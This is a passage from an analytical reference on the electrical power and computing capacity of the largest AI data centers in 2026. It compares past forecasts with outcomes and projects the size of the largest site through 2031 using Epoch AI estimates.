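Companies also differ in what they call "operational." According to Epoch AI, some give the date when a site starts to draw power, and others the date when a computing cluster first comes online. In its own study of construction speed, Epoch AI defines the one-gigawatt threshold by facility power, and by that measure New Carlisle was first.

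### Whether one training run has used a gigawatt

There is no public evidence that any single training run has used a gigawatt. In April, SpaceXAI was dividing its chips at Colossus 2 among seven models. Anthropic was due to start using the site in June, when the site approached a gigawatt, so SpaceXAI has probably never had a gigawatt of chips there to itself.

New Carlisle is a better candidate, because Anthropic is its only known user. But its IT power is just 4% above the threshold, so a gigawatt run would need almost every chip in all 18 buildings at full power. Even if Anthropic gave the entire campus to one run, at 80% of capacity, the top of the usual range, the computing hardware would draw about 830 MW and the whole facility about 995 MW. It is also unclear whether a single network connects all the buildings.

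Nor has any developer published the power use of a run spread over several sites.

### The claims from China and Wisconsin

In July 2026, the Chinese AI company Z.ai claimed to have partly switched on a one-gigawatt site. By that description, one gigawatt is the planned capacity, and the capacity in operation could be any fraction of it. If the full gigawatt had been running in July, the site would have been one of the two or three largest in the world.

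At one gigawatt, Z.ai's site would also have been far larger than the big Chinese sites that outsiders have measured. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, puts Huawei's site in Wuhu at 197 MW of IT power in early November 2026, about a fifth of Z.ai's gigawatt, and its site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 170 MW. Their planned capacities are 453 and 351 MW. Envision's Galaxy campus, also in Inner Mongolia, opened with 118 MW. *China built an AI campus's first phase at a fifth of US* (Linford, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis toured the campus and put its first phase at 120 MW, built within a year for about a fifth of the US cost.

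The gap in computing is wider than the gap in power. In early November, when Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 was still 946 MW, Horinger had 18% as much power but only 7% as much computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because Huawei's Ascend chips do less computing per watt. Estimates of computing at these sites are also less stable than estimates of power. On November 6, Epoch AI changed its view of which chips were in Wuhu and cut its estimate of the site's computing capacity by almost half, but its estimate of power by only 1%.

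Epoch AI may have missed a large Chinese site, even though it uses a lower size threshold outside the United States. Z.ai's site probably did not have a full gigawatt in July, though the evidence does not rule it out.

In June 2026, Microsoft claimed that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin was the most powerful supercomputer, referring to computing capacity rather than electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 450,000 H100-equivalents in April and May, fewer than Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio (about 760,000 by the end of May) or New Carlisle (686,000). Microsoft could still be right if "supercomputer" means a single training cluster, but that can't be checked using estimates of a site's total capacity.

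### The ranking in late November 2026

The five largest known sites are all in the United States. The facility figures below use Epoch AI's default ratios, except the one for Colossus 2. Abilene's figure is a range because it is unclear which ratio applies to Oracle, which owns the chips there.

| Site | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | about 1,680 MW | 1,475,000 |
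| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 989 to 1,154 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 811 MW | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 763 MW | 769,000 |

Abilene may therefore be the third site with a gigawatt of facility power. Its IT power last increased on November 1, from 618 to 824 MW. No site in Europe is close to a gigawatt. The largest European site in a public list that Winer analyzed is Stargate Norway, which is expected to have 230 MW by the end of 2026.

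Even forecasts a few months ahead have been unreliable. In June, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to have about a million H100-equivalents by October 1, but its late-November estimate was 770,000. New Carlisle's October date also began as a forecast, so it deserves similar caution.

The table below gives the most likely date for each threshold. In the row for average draw, the estimate of about 1,010 to 1,340 MW is Colossus 2's facility power multiplied by the usual 60 to 80% rate of use.

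| Threshold | Site | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First with 1 GW of facility power | New Carlisle | March 2026 | Moderate; the ratio of 1.2 and the opening date are both estimates |
| Second with 1 GW of facility power | Colossus 2 | April to June 2026 | Fairly high for the date, moderate for the order |
| First with 1 GW of IT power | New Carlisle or Colossus 2 | June to October 2026 | Fairly high that one had crossed by the end of October, low for the order |
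| First with an average facility draw of 1 GW | Colossus 2 | Around October 2026 | Low; no measured consumption is public |
| Largest site by IT power | Colossus 2 | Since October 28, 2026, at the latest | Moderate |
| First training run to use 1 GW | None known | No date | Moderate that none has; developers rarely publish the power use of a run |

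## The view that sites will keep growing at the recent pace

The simplest forecast is that the IT power of the largest AI data center will keep doubling every 10 months, as it has since mid-2024. Starting from 1,246 MW in late 2026, the largest site would reach about 80 GW by the end of 2031. Few analysts expect a site that large. But people extrapolated similar trends in 2024 and 2025, and sites have matched or exceeded their forecasts for dates that have passed.

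The newest record also fits the trend. Epoch AI published its curve in September 2026, fitted to records up to June. Extended to October 28, the curve gives about 1,300 MW, and Colossus 2 had an estimated 1,246 MW on that day. Epoch AI's site-by-site projection, based on known construction, was too low. Epoch AI had expected New Carlisle to hold the record in October with 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 to pass it only in February 2027. One data point a few months ahead is a weak test, but the curve was more accurate than the site-by-site projection. Epoch AI's latest projection for Colossus 2, 1,776 MW in the first quarter of 2027, is also close to the curve.

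### Four forecasts and what they measure

Some of the best-known forecasts are for the power of one site, and others are for the power of one training run, which a developer could spread over several sites.

Pilz and colleagues forecast the power of the leading supercomputer on a single campus, including cooling. They started from Colossus 1, at about 300 MW in March 2025, and extrapolated the growth they had measured among the ten leading systems. This gave 9 GW in June 2030, a doubling every 13 months. They considered 2 GW in 2028 feasible. They expected a 9 GW site to face severe problems with permits and equipment, and thought companies might divide training among several sites instead.

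RAND, a US policy research institute, published a study in January 2025 with the same lead author, Konstantin Pilz, so the two forecasts are not independent. According to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, RAND concluded that one location might need as much as 1 GW for training by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030 if the amount of computation used for training kept growing at its current rate. RAND's figure of 68 GW by 2027 is for all AI data centers together.

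*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electric power industry's research institute, put the power demand of the largest individual training runs at 100 to 150 MW in 2025. It forecast 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Epoch AI gave a full range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030. The forecasters did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and they warned that the upper end might not be feasible.

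Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the steepest and oldest forecast in June 2024, in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He started with the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which he put at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and 10 MW, and multiplied both numbers by ten every two years. This gave a training cluster of about 100 MW in 2024, 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. He called these rough, back-of-the-envelope numbers.

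| Forecast | Subject | Next few years | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | One training cluster | 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 | 100 GW |
| RAND, January 2025 | Training in one location | Up to 1 GW by 2028 | 8 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Leading system on one campus | 600 MW in June 2026, 1 GW in June 2027, 2 GW in June 2028 | 9 GW in June |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | One training run, at one or more sites | 1 to 2 GW by 2028 | 4 to 16 GW |

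IFP, a US think tank, reasoned similarly. It estimated that training compute grows about fivefold each year, and concluded that the US would probably need to be able to build 5 GW clusters within five years to stay at the forefront.

### What has come due

Aschenbrenner's figure for 2024 was accurate. Colossus 1 opened that September with 100,000 H100s on one network and about 150 MW of facility power. His 2026 figure, a gigawatt and a million H100-equivalents, is correct for sites, since Colossus 2 has passed both levels. But he was forecasting training clusters, and there is no public evidence of a gigawatt training run.

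Pilz and colleagues forecast 600 MW and 300,000 chips for June 2026, which was too low. By the middle of that month, Colossus 2 had an estimated 1,324 MW of facility power, more than twice the forecast, and about 440,000 chips. It had also already passed their figure for June 2027. Their forecasts were low partly because they used the growth rate of the top ten systems, which include slower-growing government machines. They noted that the growth rate of company-owned systems alone would have led to higher forecasts. This comparison assumes that all of Colossus 2 counts as one supercomputer.

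RAND's gigawatt in a single location arrived in 2026 instead of 2028, at least as capacity.

The figures from EPRI and Epoch AI are all for 2028 or later, but their report also listed OpenAI's plan for a 1.2 GW data center in Abilene by 2026. In November 2026 the site had between 989 and 1,154 MW of facility power, so the plan was close to schedule.

This is a good record, but it covers only the easier part of each forecast. Growing from 100 MW to a gigawatt meant that the largest sites came to use as much power as one large power plant produces. For the 2030 forecasts to come true, a single site would have to use the output of many such plants, and Pilz and colleagues knew of no industrial facility that needed even several gigawatts.

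### Why power rises even though chips improve

The computing capacity of the largest site has been doubling every 7 months and its power only every 10. Chips that do more computing per watt account for the difference:

Growth in computing = growth in power × growth in efficiency

3.3 ≈ 2.3 × 1.4

Efficiency therefore doubles about every 23 months. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in computing comes from additional power and 30% from better chips.

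Separate measurements give similar rates of improvement. Pilz and colleagues found a factor of 1.34 a year for leading supercomputers (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). EPRI and Epoch AI give a factor of 1.4 a year for nine widely used AI chips, while a broader set of 47 graphics chips improved by a factor of only 1.26 a year. The higher rate is more relevant here because the leading sites use leading chips.

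The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI uses the chips' specifications to calculate most sites' computing capacity from their power. Comparing the two Memphis sites is a cleaner check, because their owner has disclosed much of the hardware. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power in February 2025, and Colossus 2 had about 1,180 in October 2026, an increase of 1.34 times a year.

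Better chips could in principle let companies do the same computing with less electricity. In practice companies have bought more computing. EPRI and Epoch AI explain the growth in the power of training runs with a simple model:

Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

With compute growing by a factor of 4 a year, runs getting 26% longer and hardware getting 40% more efficient, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27 a year. This is close to the factor of 2.2 they measured directly. For the years to 2030, they expected training compute to keep growing by a factor of 4.2 a year and efficiency to improve by 33 to 52% a year. They expected runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20% a year, because many already took more than 100 days and developers want to release new models quickly. With these figures, the same formula shows power growing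 by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9 a year, partly because developers need larger clusters sooner if runs lengthen more slowly.

An acknowledged weakness of the model is that its factors affect one another. A developer that cannot extend its runs, for example, may accept slower growth in compute. Likewise, a breakthrough in chip efficiency might lead companies to do more computing at the same power.

Everything in this model depends on training compute, which has grown unusually steadily, by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. That growth continued as the field moved from image recognition to language models, and as better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by roughly a factor of three each year. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew attention with models that needed about 10% as much training compute as similar American ones, but every large US cloud company still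 announced substantial increases in AI investment that year. Companies keep spending because models have improved predictably with more compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

Efficiency also matters for Aschenbrenner's forecast, since he assumed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent for every year up to 2030. That was a good approximation for 2026, as Colossus 2 needs about 1.14 kW of facility power per H100-equivalent. But if efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.34 to 1.4 a year, the figure will fall to 0.30 to 0.35 kW by late 2030, and his cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would need 30 to 35 GW instead of 100. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* similarly found that a data center of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model ten times larger than he had estimated. Aschenbrenner expected companies to respond to an efficiency breakthrough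 by doing more computing with the same power.

A site could increase its computing capacity about fivefold in five years without any additional power if its owner kept replacing its chips. A forecast of slower growth in power therefore does not necessarily imply that computing capacity will stop growing.

### What a site of this size can train

The value of a large site to a developer is easiest to see from the training run it could support. Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a more precise and slower format than the eight-bit one behind the H100-equivalent. Real training runs reach only part of the peak speed, and 35% is a reasonable assumption. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds:

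1.475 million × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁷ operations

Training Grok 3, a language model that SpaceXAI released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any model for which EPRI and Epoch AI had an estimate that August. A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would use about 11 times as many operations. The site could repeat Grok 3's training in nine days and that of GPT-4, the record-holder in 2023, in about 11 hours. Some developers have probably exceeded Grok 3 since then, but they rarely publish the size of their runs.

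An elevenfold increase would only keep the industry on its trend. If the compute used in the largest training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since Grok 3, it reached about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in late November 2026. To match that, a developer would have to use the world's largest site for a single run for over three months. Training compute has grown faster than the largest site's computing capacity, which has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Longer runs can account for nearly all of the difference, but runs may not be able to keep getting longer.

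Developers could make their largest training runs considerably larger without building bigger sites. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, according to Pilz and colleagues. Developers used the rest for experiments, other models and users. They could give more of an existing site to their main run, but that would leave less for this other work.

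If training compute keeps growing fourfold each year, the largest run will reach about 3 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Colossus 2 would need almost 19 years to complete it. A site that could finish in 100 days would need 68 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 a year until then, the site would need about 18 times as much power, or 22 GW of IT power. Training entirely in eight-bit arithmetic could halve this to 11 GW, although such runs may not achieve the full gain. Extending the run to six months as well would reduce it to about 6 GW. Such choices explain much of the gap between the low and high forecasts for 2030.

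### Inference and rivalry between companies

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI companies divided their power about equally among training, experiments and inference. Newer "reasoning" models do more computing for each answer, which increases the demand for inference. EPRI and Epoch AI disagreed with observers who thought this would reduce the need for large training runs, because reasoning models also need training and improve with more of it. More training can also make a model cheaper to run for the same quality of answer, so a company that spends heavily on inference has a reason to spend heavily on training.

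Inference makes large sites less risky to build, because an owner that finishes a training run can use the same chips to serve customers or rent them to another developer, as SpaceX does with Anthropic at Colossus 2. Inference does not need one enormous site, though, since a company can answer different users' questions in different places.

Rivalry has a more direct effect on the record. Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each owned the site with the most computing capacity at some time since August 2024. The size of the largest site depends on the most ambitious of these companies rather than the average one, so the trend can continue even if four of them decide that 2 GW is enough. An advantage of extrapolating the record is that a forecaster does not need to know which company will set the next one.

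Current construction also gives the view some support when size is measured by computing capacity. Epoch AI expected little progress beyond Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return toward the trend. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach about 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana about 3.7 million in January 2028. The fitted curve gives a little over 5 million for that month, so Hyperion would have about 70% of the predicted capacity. Epoch AI reviewed the known sites that could set records and concluded that growth through 2028 was unlikely to be faster than the trend.

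### The trend extended to 2031

The table shows the IT power of the largest site at three constant growth rates, using the 1,246 MW of late November 2026 as the end-of-year figure. Record sites have grown at the 10-month rate since mid-2024, and leading supercomputers have grown at the 13-month rate since 2019.

| End of year | Doubling every 10 months | Every 12 months | Every 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
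| 2027 | 2.9 GW | 2.5 GW | 2.4 GW |
| 2028 | 6.6 GW | 5.0 GW | 4.5 GW |
| 2029 | 15 GW | 10 GW | 8.5 GW |
| 2030 | 35 GW | 20 GW | 16 GW |
| 2031 | 80 GW | 40 GW | 31 GW |

US power plants produce about 4,250 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 485 GW. A site with 80 GW of IT power would need 96 to 112 GW for the whole facility at the usual ratios. If it ran at 60 to 80% of capacity, it would use 58 to 90 GW on average, or 12 to 18% of current US generation. A 40 GW site would use 6 to 9%. New York City's demand peaks at 11 GW, according to Epoch AI, so even the smaller site would need several times as much power as the city.

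The growth rate is so uncertain that a single estimate for 2031 is almost meaningless. In Epoch AI's simulations, capacity grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9 a year. Starting from 1,246 MW, five years of growth at those rates would give a largest site of anywhere from about 9 GW to more than 250 GW. The upper figure for that one site is over half of average US electricity production.

The largest site can also be compared with the whole industry. EPRI and Epoch AI considered it plausible that AI data centers would have more than 50 GW in the United States and more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. At a 10-month doubling time, one site would have 42 to 49 GW of facility power at the end of that year, close to the 50 GW figure for the whole country. Those totals may be too low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* put worldwide capacity at about 30 GW in late 2025, roughly three times what the earlier EPRI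 and Epoch AI report implied for the middle of that year. But New Carlisle, then the largest site, had only about 2.5% of those 30 GW. A single site can grow faster than the industry for some years by taking a larger share of it, but eventually its growth has to slow to the industry's rate.

The main objection to extrapolating the recent pace is that growth can hold steady for two years and still slow within five. Between August 2024 and October 2026, the power of the largest site doubled 2.4 times. Reaching 80 GW would take six more doublings, each requiring as much new power as all the earlier doublings combined.

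Electricity forecasters have wrongly assumed before that demand would keep growing at its recent pace. In the 1970s, public utilities in Washington State set out to build five nuclear plants to meet the forecast demand. The energy shocks of that decade broke the historical trend, and the utilities completed only one plant (*Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Some customers in the Pacific Northwest still pay for reactors that never produced power.

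AI provides an example of a trend breaking in the opposite direction, toward faster growth. Extending the slow growth of the largest AI supercomputer between 2019 and early 2024 would have given less than 60 MW by October 2026. Colossus 2 had almost 30 times as much, counting the whole facility. The rapid growth now being projected forward is a departure from that earlier trend, which is a reason to doubt that any particular rate will last until 2031.

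EPRI and Epoch AI also wrote that the fourfold annual growth in training compute would almost certainly slow by the 2030s, and that the uncertainty was about "when, not if". Power that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in a decade, and hardware costs have also been roughly doubling each year.

The more moderate forecasts could come true even if growth slowed considerably, because the largest site is already ahead of where the forecasters expected it to be. That site, Colossus 2, had about 1,680 MW of facility power in late October 2026. The largest site would need to double only every 18 months to reach the 9 GW that Pilz and colleagues forecast for June 2030. RAND's forecast of 8 GW by the end of 2030 would require a doubling every 22 months. If a single site hosted all of EPRI's largest training run, the required doubling time would range from 15 months for 16 GW to 40 months for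 4 GW.

Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 GW in 2030 is the exception, since the power of the largest site would have to double every eight or nine months, faster than the recent pace. His figure of 10 GW by the end of 2028 would require doubling every 10 months, which makes it a good test of whether the trend is continuing. Epoch AI expects three record-setting sites in 2028, each with only about half the power it would have if the trend continued.

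## The view that sites will reach two to three gigawatts by 2028 and then grow more slowly

Forecasts can also start from what companies are already building. The largest sites under construction will each need about 2 to 3 GW, counting cooling, and most are due in 2028. If they open on schedule, the IT power of the largest site will double about every 20 months until then, half the recent pace. If growth continued at that rate to the end of 2031, the largest site would reach about 10 GW, compared with 80 GW on the recent trend.

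### How early construction becomes visible

A site that will need two gigawatts in 2028 is hard to hide in 2026, because most of the work appears in satellite images or permit applications long before the first chips run. Extending the curve through past records gives about 4.2 GW of IT power for May 2028, but this estimate doesn't use such evidence. Epoch AI has found no site that large, and it believes its data include most of the sites that will set records through 2028.

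How far ahead this method works depends on how long a large site takes to build. Epoch AI measures build time from the first visible land clearing or construction to the first date when it estimates the site has at least 1 GW of facility power. In November 2025, it gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for the sites it followed, based on projected dates because none of them had reached a gigawatt yet. By July 2026, it was using a median of 2 to 2.5 years, according to its *OpenAI Stargate Milam*.

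The table applies the same definition to the latest dates for five sites.

| Site | Land clearing began | 1 GW of facility power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | April to June 2026 | 13 to 15 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | November 2026, if PUE is at least 1.21 | 29 months |
| Meta Hyperion | December 2024 | End of 2028 (projected) | 48 months |
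| Meta Prometheus | April 2022 | July 2027 (projected) | 63 months |

The times for both Meta sites exceed the 2025 range. The Prometheus time is longer than a purpose-built site would need, because Meta began clearing land there before the AI boom and later added tents and other companies' buildings.

The speed at which Colossus 2 was built is the main reason to doubt that the list of sites for 2028 is complete. A company that broke ground in the summer of 2027 and built as fast as SpaceXAI could have a gigawatt of facility power before the end of 2028. But a new site would have to break ground about now to overtake the largest planned one by then, since Colossus 2 will have taken about two years to reach the 1,776 MW of IT power projected for early 2027.

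### The five largest planned sites

| Site | IT power in late 2026 | Planned IT power | Date | Planned facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | May 2028 | 2.7 to 3.2 GW |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | None | 1,117 MW, then 2,064 MW | End of 2028, end of 2029 | 2.5 GW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | March 2028 | 2.3 GW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,776 MW | First quarter of 2027 | 2.4 to 2.5 GW |
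| Stargate New Mexico | None | 1,750 MW | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 2.2 to 2.5 GW |

Two of these projections changed in November 2026. In its November 6 ranking, Epoch AI still projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1,531 MW when complete and that Hyperion would reach 1,632 MW in 2028.

Fairwater Wisconsin can be called a "2 GW" or a "3 GW" site, depending on whether the figure includes cooling. The usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, is wider than that difference and puts IT power alone between 1.6 and 3.2 GW.

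The evidence for the Wisconsin site is also weaker than its top ranking suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, one building has operated since April 2026, and a second, whose shell was almost complete in May, should open in February 2027. Two thirds of the planned power depends on nine more buildings. In May 2026 their sites were only graded land, which Microsoft was reshaping after dropping an earlier layout. Epoch AI assumes that all nine will open together two years after that point. The first building took 33 months from land clearing, and at that pace the nine would open in February 2029.

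One document suggests faster growth in Wisconsin. It shows that MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1.48 GW of Microsoft demand in the area in 2026, well above the 0.9 to 1.0 GW the first two buildings would need. Epoch AI acknowledges that this does not quite fit its timeline.

New Carlisle has a better basis for its date, because Amazon has already put up 18 buildings there. The next phase has 14 more, with a combined 888 MW according to an air-quality permit application from May 2026. Epoch AI reports that the foundations of several buildings were visible that month. The first 16 buildings took 22 months to go from a similar state to operation, and at that pace the next phase would open in March 2028. But Epoch AI's timeline also describes an image from June 3 in which the land was still bare, with no foundations. If the June description is right, construction started later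 than the calculation assumes, and the opening date should be later too.

In New Mexico, the developer STACK Infrastructure is building four large halls for Oracle and OpenAI under the name Project Jupiter. Construction began in September 2025, but Cleanview found no vertical construction as of April 2026. By June 22, Epoch AI could see structural work on the main buildings but no finished roofs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists the site's power supply as up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which produce electricity by a chemical reaction without combustion. Dividing 2.45 GW by 1.4, the standard ratio of total power to IT power, gives exactly the site's IT figure of 1,750 MW, so that figure may have been calculated from the size of the power plant. If some of the fuel cells are spares, the site will have less IT power.

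At Hyperion, construction of the buildings is well ahead of the power supply. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* reports that a satellite image from September 2026 shows three of nine buildings complete and most of the others well advanced. But its timeline shows no operating capacity until the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy Louisiana expects to finish two gas plants with a combined 1,508 MW. The rest of the capacity follows in 2029 with a third plant. In early September, Epoch AI had expected 1,676 MW at Hyperion on January 1, 2028. In less than three months, it pushed back the date for the first large block of power by a year and the date for the full site by two. The new timeline could be too pessimistic if Meta finds a temporary supply, as SpaceXAI did in Memphis with mobile generators.

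Colossus 2 is the only one of the five due before 2028, and its projection has gone up. In August, Epoch AI expected three more arrays of cooling fans to raise the site's cooling to about 1,390 MW, and mobile coolers to support the rest of a projected 1,531 MW. The site then grew faster than expected.

The next-largest sites are not far behind. The developer Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power for a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts this to about 2 GW of facility power, due in late 2028. Rankings can also depend on what counts as one site, as in nearby Abilene. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site there to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took a 900 MW site next door with the same developer, Crusoe. Epoch AI treats them as two sites, but if Crusoe operates both, they could reasonably count as one 2.1 GW site under Epoch AI's general definition.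 Even that combined site would be smaller than Colossus 2 in 2027.

### The pace that construction implies

Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW in late November 2026, and Fairwater Wisconsin should have 2,263 MW about 17.5 months later:

Doubling time = 17.5 ÷ log₂(2,263 ÷ 1,246) ≈ 20 months

Epoch AI reached the same answer in September using a different method. It fitted a line with one bend to the six past power records and five projected ones. Power grew by a factor of 2.3 a year before the bend. After it, power grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, doubling about every 20 months. The bent line scored 6.8 points better than a straight one on a standard measure that penalizes extra complexity, a margin that statisticians usually call strong. The planned power of the three sites then due in 2028 was between the second and third percentiles of what the straight line predicted.

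However, the projected slowdown begins exactly where the data change from observations to forecasts, so it could come from the forecasting method rather than the industry. Epoch AI considers the five projected points at most weak evidence that growth will slow. All five would fit the past trend if its true rate were at the slow end of the simulations.

The result also depends on which dates a forecaster uses to measure growth. The table shows the pace of growth over four periods and the size that sites would reach if each pace continued from the size of Fairwater Wisconsin.

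| Period | Doubling time | Largest site at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 (237 MW) to May 2028 (2,263 MW) | 14 months | 20 GW |
| November 2026 (1,246 MW) to May 2028 | 20 months | 10 GW |
| November 2026 to February 2029, if the Wisconsin site is late | 31 months | 5 GW |
| Early 2027 (1,776 MW) to May 2028 | about 40 months | 5 GW |

The first row includes the fast growth of 2025 and 2026, and its doubling time is close to the 13 months that researchers measured for leading supercomputers since 2019. On that reading, growth would return to its older pace with the sites due in 2028, after a period of unusually fast growth. The last row shows that the known sites add little growth after Colossus 2 finishes its current expansion. The middle figure of 10 GW of IT power would mean 12 to 14 GW for the whole facility.

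Computing capacity is now falling behind its trend as well. In June, Epoch AI expected it to return to trend around the start of 2028 because of Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. But at the end of October, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and Hyperion is now projected to have 2.8 million at the end of 2028 instead of 3.7 million in January. Fairwater Wisconsin would have 4.5 million in May 2028, a little over half the trend level. Stargate New Mexico would have 5.1 million late that year, compared with a trend level of about 15 million.

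### How the forecasts of November 2025 turned out

Anyone can soon check a forecast based on construction. In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026 and gave a month for each. It called the one in Fayetteville, Georgia, now known as Fairwater Atlanta, borderline.

Two of the outcomes come from the accounts of New Carlisle and Colossus 2 earlier in this reference. The other three come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Meta Prometheus* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The table multiplies IT power by 1.4 for Colossus 2, by 1.2 to 1.4 for Abilene and by 1.2 for the others to get facility power.

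| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Facility power in that month | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 751 MW | Reached in March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 335 MW | Reached between April and June 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 385 MW | Not reached; 763 MW at its full planned size | None can be given |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 442 MW | Projected for July 2027 | 14 months |
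| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 494 to 577 MW | Probably reached in November 2026 | about 4 months |

None of the five was on time, and the median delay was about four months. By the end of July, when all five should have passed a gigawatt, two had. The combined facility power of all five was then about 4.1 to 4.2 GW, compared with a forecast of at least 5 GW. The forecast of total power was more accurate than the forecast dates because Colossus 2 was well above a gigawatt.

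The forecasts were more accurate about which sites would lead. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach a gigawatt first and Colossus 2 second, and that is probably what happened. It also expected Colossus 2 to have the most computing capacity of any site in 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and in late November it estimated the site's capacity at 1.475 million. A delay at one site affects the record less than it affects the site's owner, because another company may set the record instead.

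The two worst misses had different causes. The error in Georgia was mainly about size, since the site had all its planned capacity by June and still fell short. More buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will use them. At Prometheus, Meta finished most of its tents and then had to wait for the gas plants that would power them.

Prometheus also shows that estimates of past capacity can change. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May and had set two world records for computing capacity that year. Infrared video from a drone on August 31 then showed warm roof vents on only four tents in a group of six, and gas turbines there running at about 69% of their capacity. Epoch AI now puts the site at 419,000 H100-equivalents from January until that day, which means it set neither record.

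These forecasts were made only two to eight months ahead, while most of the current ones are for dates at least 15 months away. Fairwater Wisconsin is an early test of forecasts at that longer range. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027, but warned that the estimate was more speculative than most. Completion was then expected in September 2027 and is now expected in May 2028, so the date slipped by eight months within eight months of the forecast. The first phase opened only about a month late, which suggests that near dates are much more reliable than far ones.

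Epoch AI has started to allow for delays in some cases. For Stargate's site in Milam County, Texas, Epoch AI's median build time implied a date of January 2028, but it chose the end of that year because delays are more common than early finishes. It has not made the same allowance for the nine unbuilt halls in Wisconsin. The largest planned site is therefore more likely to open late than early.

### Announced campuses and the years after 2028

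The main weakness of this view is that almost any survey of construction will show growth slowing in later years, because many of the sites that will open then have not been started. A site that opens in late 2031 may not break ground until 2029. Epoch AI thinks its data probably cover the largest sites only until 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site in its early-November ranking of planned capacity, would be complete that year, so the ranking, taken literally, implies that the largest site will be no bigger in 2031 than in 2028.

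Colossus 2 illustrates the size of this error. SpaceXAI began clearing land for it in February 2025, so even a perfect survey of construction sites in November 2024 would have missed what became the largest data center two years later. If the survey had correctly projected New Carlisle, its projected record for November 2026 would have been 1,037 MW, about 17% below the 1,246 MW at Colossus 2. That error is small for two years, but over five years the survey would miss several generations of sites.

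Announcements look further ahead than construction does. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 announced projects of over 100 MW. Uptime Institute certifies data centers and studies the industry. Six of the campuses on its list have 5 GW or more of announced power:

| Campus | Location | Announced | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Energy and Intelligence Campus | Amarillo, Texas | March 2025 | 11 GW |
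| Wonder Valley | Alberta, Canada | December 2024 | 7.5 GW |
| Hyperion | Louisiana | December 2024 | 7 GW |
| UAE-US AI Campus | Abu Dhabi | May 2025 | 5 GW |
| Data City | Laredo, Texas | March 2025 | 5 GW |
| GW Ranch | Pecos County, Texas | August 2025 | 5 GW |

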